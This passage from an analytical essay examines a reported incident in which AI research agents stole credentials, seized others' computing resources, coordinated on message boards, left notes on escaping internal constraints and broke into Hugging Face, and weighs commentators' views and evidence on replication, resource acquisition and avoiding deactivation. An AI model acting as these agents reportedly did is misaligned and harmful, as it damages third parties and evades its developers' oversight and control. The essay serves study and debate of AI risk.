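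This explains how the attack succeeded much better than why the agents attempted it. The hundredfold reduction isn't due only to containment, since different instructions also change what a model tries to do. Even with that reduction, such an attack would be possible at this scale. Suppose one agent in a thousand would start an attack and a company runs 20,000 of them. The company should expect 20 attempts. If the tendency were cut to a hundredth, it should expect 0.2, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

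All three explanations are probably partly right, but score-seeking is the best-supported account of motive. Researchers could get better evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and test what happens when developers remove particular parts of that data. If the behaviour disappeared when developers removed the exercises that had rewarded probing, that would favour learned score-seeking. To test for convergence, researchers could give agents tasks they can solve, tell them truthfully that their answers have passed, and see whether they still collect credentials.

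### What advocates and critics made of it

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, responded to the intrusion before OpenAI and METR published their reports. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. Some people had said the AI was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but Alexander replied that misalignment was always going to work like that. He gave the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that obeys an order to make paperclips by converting the world into them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes a similar point in *Going rogue* about the claim that the agents "didn't go rogue". He argues that if the phrase also covers an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips, it gives no reason to stop worrying.

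Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that Yudkowsky tends to respond to events of this kind by saying he has lived through this timeline in his imagination so often that it can't affect him. Someone whose theory had led them to expect such an event would say that, but calculating the likelihood ratio requires a probability from before the event, which his response doesn't include. By contrast, one of METR's investigators said she was surprised. Her post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives her personal view and calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

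Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and works on the risk of misaligned AI, disagreed with friends who thought the incident proved that current alignment methods don't work. In a quote published by Astral Codex Ten, he said he suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training at all. If so, the incident couldn't show that such training fails, though he added that the training might not have prevented it. METR later reported that the research model was neither a version trained only to be helpful nor one built to demonstrate dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the report, so it remains partly unclear whether his suspicion was right.

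Other critics blame the set-up. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, accepts that there are reasons for concern but compares the evaluation to crash-testing cars without their seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes. The comparison is fair to OpenAI's public products, which have those protections. It is less reassuring about the company's own research, where the agents ran without them and did real damage to somebody else. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the incident as a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and wants people to write about it the way investigators write about a plane crash. He dislikes phrases such as "giddy with excitement", which comes from a popular essay that described the agents as a series of civilisations. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, also criticises that essay for describing the agents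 in human terms. These criticisms of style are fair, and Summerfield and colleagues had given the same warning a year earlier, but they don't change the fact that the agents divided up work and broke into a company.

The economist Tyler Cowen seems somewhat reassured by how little harm the agents did. Astral Codex Ten replies that a cancer can be serious even if its only symptom is a mild cough. Doctors know this because they have watched many cancers progress, but nobody has yet watched an AI go from stealing credentials to something worse, so the limited damage is weak evidence in either direction.

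How far the incident supports link 5 depends on the rival view it is compared with. Suppose a believer in the link had given a 40% chance that agents would make an unauthorised grab for resources on this scale by the end of 2026, and a critic who thought of language models as tools with no goals had given it 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 8, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now be 89% confident in the believer's view. A critic who expected training to produce obsessive score-seekers might have given it 30%, which would lower the ratio to 1.3 and that confidence to 57%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody named here published such a number beforehand, but they show why Alexander could call the incident textbook and still find it hard to understand anyone who changed their mind because of it.

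### Replication, resources and deactivation

The best shared crux that the Forecasting Research Institute's participants found in 2023 was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. METR has not reached that conclusion, and its investigation of the intrusion wasn't meant to answer the question. The evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

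The evidence is strongest for acquiring resources. The agents obtained working credentials, took over other people's computing resources, and gained extensive access to a real company's systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, lists unauthorised resource acquisition and deception among the warning signs in several incidents that OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute reported within a few weeks. A sceptic who had assigned the whole question a probability of 1% should probably raise that figure on this evidence alone, but the size of the increase depends on the other two abilities.

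There is much less evidence of replication. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent copying its own model to another computer, and OpenAI started all the copies that took part. The agents did pass on what they had learned. The one that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and Astral Codex Ten quotes a Reuters report that an agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board in July, new agents set up another within days. This shows how reliably the model would reinvent the same trick under the same conditions, but it doesn't count as an agent surviving.

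A model trying to replicate in the wild would face harder conditions than these. It would need to move a very large file, find and pay for powerful computers to run it on, and keep access to them while their owners and its developers searched for it. In July, OpenAI supplied the computers and the budget without knowing what the agents were using them for.

Palisade's tests, in which a model can interfere with a script in a small test environment, are the most direct evidence on avoiding deactivation. Alexander asked whether the July agents would have resisted if OpenAI had tried to switch them off to stop them from getting a good score. The intrusion doesn't settle this, because OpenAI didn't realise what was happening until 19 July. The one accidental test came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process probably killed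 them without warning. All eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.
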